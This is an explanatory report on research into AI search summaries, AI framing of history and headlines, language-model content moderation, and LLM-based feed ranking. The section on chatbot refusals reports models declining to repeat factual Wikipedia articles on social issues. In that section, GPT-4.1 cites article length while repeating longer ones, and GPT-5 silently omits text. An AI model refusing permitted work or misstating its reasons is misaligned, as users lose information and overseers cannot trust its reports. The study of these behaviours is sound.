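Hiding the overviews from a randomly chosen group avoids both problems, because the two groups made the same kinds of searches in the same weeks and differed systematically only in whether they saw the overviews. Searches for which Google had no overview provide a check on the design. The extension had nothing to hide in those searches, so the groups should have clicked equally often, and they very nearly did (0.63 against 0.66).

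People in the ordinary-Google group made an average of 0.38 clicks per search with an overview and 0.63 per search without one. That 40% gap is almost exactly the effect that the experiment measured. The experiment was needed to establish that the type of search hardly distorted this simple comparison in this sample.

All participants in Agarwal and Sen's *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026) used Chrome on a desktop computer, so the results may not apply to phones, where users may have to tap "Show more" to see an AI Overview's sources. People who do paid online studies are also probably more practised at searching than average. The experiment had fewer participants than the roughly 1,500 planned, but this matters little because the researchers had calculated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points.

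Two weeks is also too short to show slow changes in habit. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Padilla and colleagues of 2,041 Americans who started using chatbots in 2022 and 2023. Their use of search engines stayed the same for about five months, then fell by 21.7%. The extension experiment's published results also don't separate news from other subjects, which is the biggest gap for anyone interested in public affairs.

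### Other counts of lost visits

The best-known observational study comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 900 US adults, chosen to be as representative as possible, throughout March 2025. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1% of visits. They also ended their browsing session more often when there was an overview (26% against 16%). Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the query and for individual habits.

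Google dismissed the study as relying on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. One obvious weakness is that Pew fetched the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so it will have recorded overviews that some users never saw and missed others that users did see. Such errors usually make two groups look more alike, so the true gap was probably larger. Pew's proportional gap (47% fewer clicks) is fairly close to the experimental result. The click rates themselves look so different largely because Pew recorded only the next step after each page visit, while Agarwal and Sen counted every click.

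Wikipedia publishes the daily views of every article, which allows a different kind of test. Google began trying out AI Overviews in the United States in March 2024 but did not bring them to India, Japan, Indonesia or Brazil until mid-August. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, treated this timetable as a natural experiment, because it exposed some people to AI Overviews and not others for reasons unrelated to what they were reading. They compared 52,262 English articles with versions of the same articles in Hindi, Japanese, Indonesian and Portuguese, for 146 days before and after the trial began. If interest in a subject fades everywhere, all the versions should lose readers, so they attributed any extra loss in English to AI Overviews. They estimated that AI Overviews reduced views of the English articles by about 15%.

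That figure depends heavily on whether one compares losses in views or in percentages. The average English article went from 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a loss of 242. The average article in the other four languages went from about 153 to 133, a loss of 21. Subtracting 21 from 242 leaves 221 views, or 15% of the original English figure. But the English articles lost 16.6% of their views and the others lost 13.5%, so English did only about 3.5% worse. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also report 3.5% from their model of proportional changes, and 8.1% from a third method.

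They prefer the larger estimate, partly because publishers earn money per visit. But a general decline in reading would surely take more daily views from a page with 1,458 than from a page with 153. Assuming equal percentage losses seems more natural than assuming equal numbers of lost views, and that favours the lower estimates. However, all three methods understate the effect of seeing an overview, because many readers of the English Wikipedia live outside the United States and Google was showing overviews for only some American searches at the time. The Wikipedia data support a loss of traffic but give a poor estimate of its size.

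### From lost visits to less reporting

An AI Overview about the closure of a high street depends on a reporter having gone to the council meeting. The local paper pays that reporter with money from advertisers and subscribers, many of whom first found the paper through a search. If the paper gets 40% of its visits from Google and loses 19% of those, its total visits fall by 7.6%, but the meeting costs as much to cover as before. After enough losses of that size, the paper may stop sending anyone. A later overview would then have little to draw on except the council's press release.

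Publishers report much larger losses. UCLA Anderson Review notes that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff. But Google only launched AI Overviews for all American users in May 2024, about two years into that period, so they can't explain the whole decline. None of the traffic studies measured whether publishers produced less reporting as a result. The nearest evidence is earlier research, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, which found that the size of Wikipedia's audience affects how much its volunteers contribute.

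Publishers may gain from intermediaries. When Google News shut down in Spain in 2014, visits to Spanish news sites fell, because the service had been sending them readers. An AI Overview, however, can answer a reader's question without a visit to the publisher's site. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 from locations around the world and found that AI answers also linked to less-visited websites significantly less often than ordinary results did. Small publishers could therefore lose both clicks and citations.

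Google disputes that there is a problem. Liz Reid, its head of search, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable". That could be true even if each overview reduces clicks to websites, as long as people search more. Agarwal and Sen found no clear sign of extra searching, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a noticeable increase. People without overviews made 5 fewer searches than the other group's average of 98, with a margin of error from 22 fewer to 12 more.

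Reid has also argued that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. If overviews mainly removed worthless visits, people who never saw overviews should have returned quickly to the results or left pages within seconds more often. The June version of the experiment found no meaningful difference in use of the back button, visits shorter than ten seconds or time spent on the page. This is fairly strong evidence against Google's claim, at least for desktop users. Google's other point, that overviews are comparatively rare on news searches, is better supported, so the average loss of clicks probably overstates the loss to news sites.

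On 3 June 2026 Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features such as AI Overviews, and out of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also requires Google to credit publishers in AI results with clear links and to give them detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI features. Google has nine months to comply, until early March 2027. Two weeks after the first order, the CMA issued its *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), which requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria.

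Agarwal and Sen doubt that opting out will bring many readers back. If one newspaper withdraws its articles, Google can write the overview from other sources and still place it above the newspaper's link. A newspaper that is the only source for a story is in a better position, because Google may have nothing to summarise without it. The CMA expects that being able to refuse will help publishers mainly when they negotiate payment. Payment would replace some lost advertising revenue, but Agarwal and Sen point out that it would not replace the subscribers and direct relationships that visits bring.

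### What readers learn

AI Overviews reduce clicks, but the same experiment suggests that some people may learn more from them and others less. In the June figures, people click no organic result in 54 of every 100 searches for which Google has an AI Overview, even when the overview is hidden. They click one in about 27 even when it is shown. The overview replaces a visit to a website only in the remaining 19, assuming that it never causes one. In those 19 searches, people may well learn less than they would have from an article. In the 54, they would otherwise have seen only titles and snippets, so they may learn more. Agarwal and Sen did not test anyone's knowledge, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

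How much people learn from a text depends partly on its form. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) tested readers with the same questions before and after they read about scientific research, and measured the improvement. Readers gained the most from news articles, which also took the longest to read. They learned significantly less from tweets than from news articles or the abstracts of scientific papers, but the difference between articles and abstracts was not significant. The tweets were not AI summaries, but the result suggests that people who read a few sentences instead of an article save time but learn less.

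However, people don't necessarily learn less from text written by a language model. In the same project, the researchers generated science news using expected knowledge gain as the target, and human readers learned more from it. Commercial summaries have other targets, such as brevity, and nobody outside the companies knows how much weight they give to learning.

The accuracy of an AI answer matters more when people don't check it. Aral and colleagues describe two experiments on search tools in which people who used a language model did about as well as people who used traditional search when the model was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. In another large experiment, adding links and citations to AI answers made people trust them more, even when the citations were incorrect or invented. Trust rose more among people with less education and those who worked outside the technology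 industry.

This is worrying because readers take the links as a sign of reliability but open them on only about 1% of visits. Few will therefore discover how often the linked pages fail to confirm the answer, as they did in Oumi's test.

### A strike in Seattle

An accurate summary can also influence opinions through its framing. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* with 1,912 Americans. Each participant read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and the 1968 campaign by the Third World Liberation Front, a group of student organisations that demanded courses on the history and culture of ethnic minorities.

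Some participants read text from Wikipedia. The others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher, or to adopt liberal or conservative opinions. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether school and university courses should promote social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

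| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The second row is interesting because nobody had asked the model for a slant, yet its default text moved opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal text. The shift is small in absolute terms. A difference of 0.10 equals one reader in ten moving a full point to the left while the rest stay where they were.

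The finding is also less secure than the others. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summary had no significant effect in any of the three groups. Small samples are probably part of the reason. Each text had about 480 readers, and reliably detecting a d of 0.14 takes around 800 per text, even without splitting the sample by ideology. But a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence for no effect against evidence for some effect, moderately favoured no effect within each group. The default result needs repeating with a larger sample.

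The liberal framing moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, while the conservative framing had a significant effect only on people who were already conservative. Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction to write from a conservative viewpoint may have conflicted with the model's latent bias and made the text less effective. In further tests, GPT-4o also tended to give a liberal framing to summaries of similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots.

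The experiment used texts about history, so these numbers do not measure the effect of AI news summaries. Readers of today's news have usually heard other accounts of the same events, which should dilute the influence of any one summary. The experiment compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, so it does not show how far either is from neutral. Participants answered immediately, and the effect may have faded within days. OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4o, and current products may slant differently. The browser summaries that Xia and colleagues audited, for example, were usually milder than their sources. The effect could be larger than the experiment suggests if one model gives the same person a similar slant on hundreds of subjects, but testing that would require a much longer study.

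### Rewriting headlines for the other side

If framing can shift opinions, a model might also reframe partisan news so that opponents are willing to consider it. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tried this with ten opinion pieces from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel. They picked the ten that conservatives had trusted least in an earlier test, and used only the headlines and one-line teasers, which OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote.

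In the first experiment, the model could only replace emotive words with milder ones. "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" became "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate". The 176 conservative participants saw some headlines in the original version and some in the new one. The rewriting had no detectable effect on how biased, trustworthy or complete they found the headlines, or on how open they were to considering the writer's view. A separate group of conservatives, who saw both versions side by side, rated the milder one slightly less biased (59 against 63 on a scale of 100).

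In the second experiment, Feroz and Kunst let the model restructure the sentences and told it to adopt "a conservative communication style". The same headline became "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination". Conservatives rated the new headlines 0.37 points higher for trustworthiness and 0.15 points higher for completeness on seven-point scales. They also found the headlines less biased and were more open to the writer's perspective. The 172 liberals in the experiment also trusted the new headlines slightly more, by 0.16 points.

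It is debatable whether this counts as "debiasing", because the rewrite turns an accusation into a report that unnamed people hold a view. When other conservatives compared the original headlines with the rewritten versions, 38% of their judgments were that a factual claim had been added, removed or changed, compared with 24% for the word swaps. Some of the extra trust may come from the headline claiming less. Participants read only the headlines, so it is unknown whether conservatives would have found the articles' arguments any more convincing.

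Feroz and Kunst repeated both experiments with simulated readers. For each participant, they gave a language model a matching profile, including age, gender, race, politics and trust in the media, and had it answer the same questions. News organisations have a reason to want this to work, because simulated readers cost almost nothing and answer immediately.

In the simulation of the word swaps, all six OpenAI models that the researchers tried, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, predicted improvements on every measure, but real conservatives had shown none. A publisher relying on those predictions would have rewritten its headlines without improving conservatives' responses. For the deeper reframing, the models predicted the direction of the effects correctly but exaggerated some of them. For example, simulated conservatives lowered their ratings of bias by 0.96 points, compared with 0.34 for real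 ones. Three of the models also wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly.

The models also wrongly predicted that the reframing would have the strongest effects on people who identify most with their political side. Among the human participants, how strongly people identified with their side made no detectable difference, and the reframing worked best on those with little trust in the media.

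## Language models as content moderators

Social media platforms are giving language models more of their content moderation, because a model can apply a written rule to millions of posts a day in many languages. But even a fairly accurate model makes many mistakes when nearly all the posts it checks are harmless.

### From a written rule to a removed post

When a resident comments that local councillors should be taught a lesson, a language model reads the comment alongside the platform's rule, which might ban threats of physical harm but allow obvious exaggeration. The model returns a label and a score, often with a short reason such as "implies violence against local officials".

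The platform's software then turns the output into an action. For example, it might remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.8 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and either put a warning on those between 0.6 and 0.8 or show them to fewer people. The cut-offs can matter as much as the model. *Digital Guardians* (2025) tested Perspective, a comment-scoring tool from Google, on 1,592 reader comments from German online newspapers. The best cut-off was 0.38, but with a cut-off of 0.8, Perspective flagged six comments and missed 323 hateful ones.

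A user whose post is removed can usually appeal, and a person or another model then reviews the post. The user can dispute the reason the first model gave for its label. However, the model generates that reason the same way it generates any other text, so the stated reason may not be what determined the label.

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) reports that the first automated moderation systems searched for banned words and missed most real hate speech. Platforms then moved to classifiers such as Perspective, which are usually smaller than language models and learn from posts that people have already labelled. A classifier learns the rule only from these examples, so if the platform decides to allow threats that are plainly jokes, people have to label new posts and engineers have to retrain it. A language model reads the written policy, so somebody can make the same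 change by adding a sentence.

OpenAI promoted its models for content moderation in August 2023, as *ChatGPT can you solve the content moderation dilemma* (2024) recounts. In October 2025 the company released gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model that reads whatever policy developers supply. OpenAI warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Classifiers are also much cheaper to run, so it can make sense to scan everything with a classifier and use a language model to examine the posts that the classifier flags.

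### What platforms do now

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, started by using language models to identify harmless posts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company had trained models on its rules and was using them to take posts out of the queue for human review when it was highly confident that the posts were harmless. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that the company would use such models more widely over the next few years.

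Meta made its plan more specific in March 2026. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company will switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where the new systems have consistently beaten the existing ones in tests. People will still write the rules and make the decisions with the greatest impact, including the final decision on appeals against losing an account. Users can also appeal against the removal of a single post, but Meta does not promise that a person will decide those appeals. On the same day, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would soon cut back on the outside firms that supply human moderators.

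*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report from October 2024 that TikTok was cutting hundreds of jobs in a shift towards AI moderation. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation, and X's 2023 report gave its number of moderators for several languages. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, fining X €120 million for breaching transparency obligations.

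In early results, Meta reported that its AI systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. But Meta chose which results to publish and did not give sample sizes. None of the published results concerns hate speech or political argument, where the right decision depends much more on context than it does for a fake login page.

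Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, had announced that AI would help measure prevalence from the next report onwards. Earlier changes in how human reviewers labelled the samples had already affected the nudity figures. Some of the reported decline may therefore come from the new way of measuring.

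### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform uses a language model to check one million posts, of which 1% break a rule. The model catches 90% of the posts that break the rule and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. It therefore flags 9,000 of the 10,000 violations and 49,500 of the other 990,000 posts. Only about 15% of its 58,500 flags are correct.

| Posts that break the rule | Innocent posts flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
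| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 0.29% | 5% | 2,610 | 49,855 | 5% |
| 0.29% | 1% | 2,610 | 9,971 | 21% |

Cutting the share of innocent posts that the model flags from 5% to 1% removes four fifths of the wrong flags, but more than half of the remaining flags are still wrong. For 90% of flags to be right, the model could flag only about one innocent post in 1,000.

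The last two rows use a real base rate (the share of posts that break the rule). Tonneau and colleagues sampled from a record of all 375 million public tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Three native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets. Across eight languages, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful under Twitter's policy.

Tonneau and colleagues then tested GPT-5.1, Perspective and several open classifiers on these tweets. None was reliable enough to remove posts by itself. GPT-5.1 could find a large share of the hate speech only by also flagging a great many harmless tweets. The classifiers' most common mistake was to flag tweets that were rude but attacked no protected group. Such tweets made up 38% of those with the highest scores. The classifiers also flagged tweets that quoted hate speech rather than expressing it.

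The test was fairly hard because GPT-5.1 got only a short definition and one tweet, without the surrounding conversation. A newer model with a full policy and more context would probably do better. But disagreement among people limits how well any model can score. In one part of the sample, all three annotators agreed on only 103 of the 423 tweets that at least one of them called hateful.

Meta's removals are much more accurate than the first row of the table. In its latest report, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct. Meta estimates this by having people label samples of its decisions. It improved its accuracy in the United States partly by raising its cut-offs and adding layers of review, which tends to let more violations through. The figure does not count those. A platform that removed 500 of 10,000 violations and 50 innocent posts would also be 91% accurate,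 with 95% of the violations still online. (Leaked documents that Tonneau and colleagues cite indicate that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021.)

Small error rates also add up on a platform of this size. In December 2024, Meta removed millions of posts and other items a day and estimated that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes. That would be at least a couple of hundred thousand wrongful removals a day. By the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta, it was wrongly removing less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This figure is compatible with an error in one of every ten removals, because Meta removes less than 1% of posts.

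A more promising use for an unreliable classifier is to rank posts so that people can review the highest-scoring ones and make the decisions themselves. The tools that Tonneau and colleagues tested were poor at deciding which tweets were hateful but good at ranking them. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated this, giving priority to tweets that were already attracting attention. With the number of moderators X had reported, the system would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages. They conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. This is convincing for English and German but less so for Arabic, which would need at least ten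 times as many moderators as German for a similar result. The simulation also assumes that reviewers act quickly and recognise every hateful tweet they see.

### The same post, different verdicts

Whether a post stays up can depend on which company's model the platform uses. Fasching and Lelkes tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences, most of which combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, an insult and sometimes a call to action. The systems were moderation tools from OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models, and Perspective. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's tool.

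These averages somewhat overstate the disagreement, because a score of 0.5 can mean different things in different systems and a platform can adjust its cut-off to match. OpenAI's tool appears to flag sentences above about 0.40, and Mistral's above 0.63. But adjusting the cut-off can't fix differences in how the systems treat groups relative to one another. For the same insults, OpenAI's tool gave an average score of 0.81 when the target was Christians and 0.42 when it was "woke people", while Perspective gave 0.59 and 0.51. A platform that switched between these two tools would therefore change which groups it protected, even if its rules stayed the same.

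Fasching and Lelkes gave the models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see how each system classifies it by default. Many platforms' rules protect religions but not political groups, and giving a model a written policy would settle which of these groups it should protect. The models should therefore disagree less when a platform supplies its own rule. The general language models in the study are from 2024, so the exact scores are out of date.

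Slurs are harder to handle with a written rule. For sentences that called a group "great people" but used a racial slur for it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's tool gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Claude responded to the slur, and OpenAI's tool to the friendly tone. This difference matters for reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. A system that responds to the word will remove their conversations, but judging by tone will let some real abuse through. Neither system can make an exception for group members without information about who is writing, and platforms have good reasons not to record their users' race or sexuality.

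Dialect can cause moderation systems to flag too much or too little. Fasching and Lelkes cite earlier research in which automated systems disproportionately penalised African American English. In the German newspaper test, Perspective returned an error for some comments, including one in dialect, and these were counted as harmless. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, Google's and Amazon's, and found that they both over-moderated and under-moderated hate speech against particular groups and linguistic variations. Most of this evidence comes from classifiers and ready-made tools. Language models that are given a detailed policy may handle dialect better, but they need separate tests.

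A model's instructions can also make it a partisan moderator. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models answer a political questionnaire while playing many invented people. For each model, they picked 400 roles with extreme political views and had the model classify the same posts in each role. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, scored 80.8% without a role and averaged 81.3% with one. But Llama-3.1-70B flagged 37% of posts when playing left-wing libertarians and 32% when playing right-wing authoritarians.

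The differences were larger for 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled as hateful. These are the shares that Llama-3.1-70B flagged:

| Target of the post | In a left-wing role | In a right-wing role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberals | 70% | 51% |
| Democrats | 65% | 49% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% |
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% |

In either role, the model was stricter about attacks on the side it was assigned. Qwen2.5-32B did the same, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B flagged more posts when given left-wing roles, whoever the target was. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that assigning models different personality types also changed their hate-speech labels.

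Platforms are unlikely to tell their moderation models to act as extreme partisans, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about current practice. The more useful finding is that a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the bias. Civelli and colleagues found it only by separating the posts by target. An outside auditor could do the same if platforms released the posts they remove.

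### What chatbots refuse to repeat

AI companies also moderate what their own models write. When a chatbot refuses to discuss a subject, the user may go without the information, even though no post has been removed. Companies can change their moderation rules overnight without an announcement, and a single audit would not detect the change.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that prompts models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues and records when they refuse. Wikipedia articles are mostly sober and factual, so a refusal probably has more to do with the subject than with the wording.

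In the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Its refusals were heavily concentrated on subjects that are sensitive in China. It refused about 31% of articles on those subjects, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5.

Dai and colleagues treat the gap between the two OpenAI models as confirmation of OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 refuses less. However, GPT-4.1 cited the length of the article in 70% of its refusals, compared with 5% for GPT-5. Without those refusals, both models' refusal rates would have been a little over 1%. It is unclear whether they should count. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat the article on the persecution of Uyghurs, citing its "extraordinary length and complexity", yet it repeated more than 380 longer articles, so the stated reason may have had little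 to do with the refusal. The refusal rates also exclude cases where GPT-5 left out or replaced parts of a text without openly refusing.

Refusals on some subjects rose suddenly. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two articles about abortion, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", raising its refusal rate for that category from zero to 20%. Dai and colleagues suggest a possible connection to a law on abortion pills that Texas was passing that week, but acknowledge that this is speculation. Each subject had so few articles that two refusals were enough to raise the rate by 20 percentage points.

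Chance also affects the results, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. To check the abortion result, Dai and colleagues sent some requests to GPT-4.1 100 times each. It refused to repeat "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated article. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that article in the regular test. The reruns suggest that GPT-4.1 did tend to refuse articles on abortion, but that a single answer is weak evidence about any one article.

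The test is limited because hardly anyone asks a chatbot to recite Wikipedia. A model that refuses to repeat an article may still summarise it or answer questions about it, as GPT-5 offered to do in several cases. The refusal rates are therefore better for detecting changes in a company's rules than for estimating how often users go without an answer.

### Speed, languages and the people who review posts

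Language models don't need to be perfect to improve on past moderation. In Tonneau and colleagues' sample, 80% of hateful tweets were still online five months after posting, including several that openly called for mass violence. Twitter had removed hateful tweets only slightly more often than other tweets.

Speed is the clearest advantage of using language models as moderators. People see most posts soon after publication, and a model can check a post before many of them do. But a fault in a central system can quickly affect users everywhere, while a tired human reviewer's mistakes are limited to one queue. In late 2025, a bug at Meta briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

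Meta's new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. This is a weaker argument for the new systems than it looks, because coverage only means that a system produces an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. On the tweets from 2022, the models did especially badly in non-European languages. The best classifier's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks hateful tweets above others (1 is perfect), was 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and 0.02 in Turkish. Accuracy figures by language would be the best test of Meta's claim, but it has not published them for its new systems.

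A model can apply a written rule more consistently than thousands of reviewers who work in shifts. In the German test, OpenAI's moderation tool labelled the 1,592 comments three times, and its totals changed by no more than two comments. Consistency helps users learn what to expect, but it does not make the rule fair. A model that consistently misreads a dialect will repeatedly remove its speakers' posts. Platforms can also replace a model without telling users, so the same post may get a different result a month later.

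Moderation work can also seriously harm people who look at violent and abusive material all day. Models should reduce the number of people who do this job, but may make it worse for those who remain. When Meta's models take harmless posts out of the review queue, the posts left for human reviewers are on average more disturbing. Dai and colleagues also point out that low-paid workers label similar material to train the automated systems. Meta would need to publish how much harmful content each reviewer sees, and for how long, to show that using models protects them.

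The evidence supports using models to rank posts and approve obviously harmless ones, while leaving difficult cases to people. Fully automatic removal is easier to defend for scams and spam than for hate speech or political argument, where the rules are vaguer and a wrongful removal silences someone in a public debate.

### From removals to beliefs

There is very little evidence on whether a model's removals change what the wider public believes. Tonneau and colleagues measured removals and engagement, Fasching and Lelkes measured scores, and Civelli and colleagues measured labels. None of them asked readers what they believed before and after a platform removed content.

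Removing hateful tweets would probably have little direct effect on the average user. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that a typical Twitter user with a chronological feed would have seen about one hateful tweet every two days and a violent one every three weeks, a tiny part of what that user reads. The effect could be much larger for people who follow aggressive accounts, and for members of the targeted groups, who may stop posting if the abuse continues.

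Research that Tonneau and colleagues cite links exposure to online hate with attacks on refugees in Germany. This does not show that removing posts prevents such attacks, because the people who wrote them may move to another platform or their followers may take the removal as proof of censorship. If a platform keeps wrongly deleting posts in which people describe the racism they have experienced, other users may come to think racism is rarer than it is.

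To measure any of this, a platform would have to hide the same posts from a randomly chosen group of users but not from others, then survey both groups. Outside researchers could hide posts with a browser extension, as Agarwal and Sen did with AI Overviews, but they could not restore posts the platform had already removed.

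## Ranking social media posts with a language model

Content moderation removes a small fraction of posts, but ranking affects all of them, because most people see only the top of a feed. Platforms have long ranked posts by how likely each user is to react. A language model can also score every post on a written criterion, such as whether it insults people for their politics, and the platform can use that score to move the post up or down.

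### From a score to a place in the feed

The platform starts with a prediction of how strongly a user will engage with each post. A language model scores the same posts on the written criterion. The software then combines the two numbers and sorts the feed by the result. If the criterion is hostility, the simplest combination is a subtraction:

final score = predicted engagement − w × hostility

The platform chooses w, the weight of the penalty. Suppose it sets w to 0.2 and ranks three posts about the closed high street for a resident's feed.

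| Post | Predicted engagement | Hostility | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Anyone who voted for this hates our town" | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| "The council has ignored the shopkeepers again" | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| A map of the new delivery bays | 0.18 | 0.0 | 0.18 |

The penalty reverses the order of the feed, moving the insult from first to last and the map from last to first. This result depends as much on the penalty's weight as on the model's scores. In this feed, a weight below 0.12 changes nothing, and a weight above 0.15 reverses the whole order.

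### What Grok does in X's feed

In October 2025, Elon Musk announced that X would hand its entire ranking system to Grok, which would process over 100 million posts a day (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026, *Polarization by Default*). The documentation that X (2026) published with the code of its "For You" feed describes something narrower than a chatbot reading and judging each post.

X ranks posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and adapted it from the published code of Grok-1. The model uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each candidate post, including liking it, replying, lingering on it, reporting it and blocking its author. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for blocks, mutes and reports, then adds up the results and sorts the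 posts by total. The documentation describes no written criterion for what makes a good post. A separate service called Grox classifies posts by subject and checks them for spam and violations of X's rules.

The weights determine how much each predicted response counts toward a post's score. The only recent figures come from Mick, an X user who studies each code release with the help of Claude. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, he reports that X multiplies the predicted probability of a like by 0.708, that of a reply between people who follow each other by 20, and that of a "not interested" response by −55.72. If so, a 1% chance of a reply between mutual followers adds more to a post's score than a 20% chance of a like. Mick also found that a Grok spam check labels posts that fish for replies, and that these posts are meant to get no points for predicted replies. He could not confirm that this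 rule is active because one switch is missing from the public code.

X often changes its ranking system. In July 2026 it began to rank posts higher when the author and reader follow each other (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). Musk said in October that X was developing models to better predict how long people will view a post and whether they will finish reading it (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*). A study of X's feed may therefore describe a version that X no longer uses.

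A model trained to predict engagement can rank angry posts higher, even if no one designed it to, because angry posts get reactions. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 X users with the personal values they stated in a survey. The users were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with, and X was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with their values, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

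### Moving hostile posts up and down

In a 2025 *Science* paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether hostile posts increase affective polarisation, or dislike of the opposing party's supporters. Researchers often measure this by asking people how warmly they feel towards the other side on a scale from 0 to 100. A 2024 draft, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the method in detail.

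The 1,256 participants were American X users, two thirds of them Democrats and one third Republicans. They joined in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were political. For ten days they used X in a desktop browser with an extension that the researchers had written. The extension left the feed unchanged for the first three days and altered it for the next seven.

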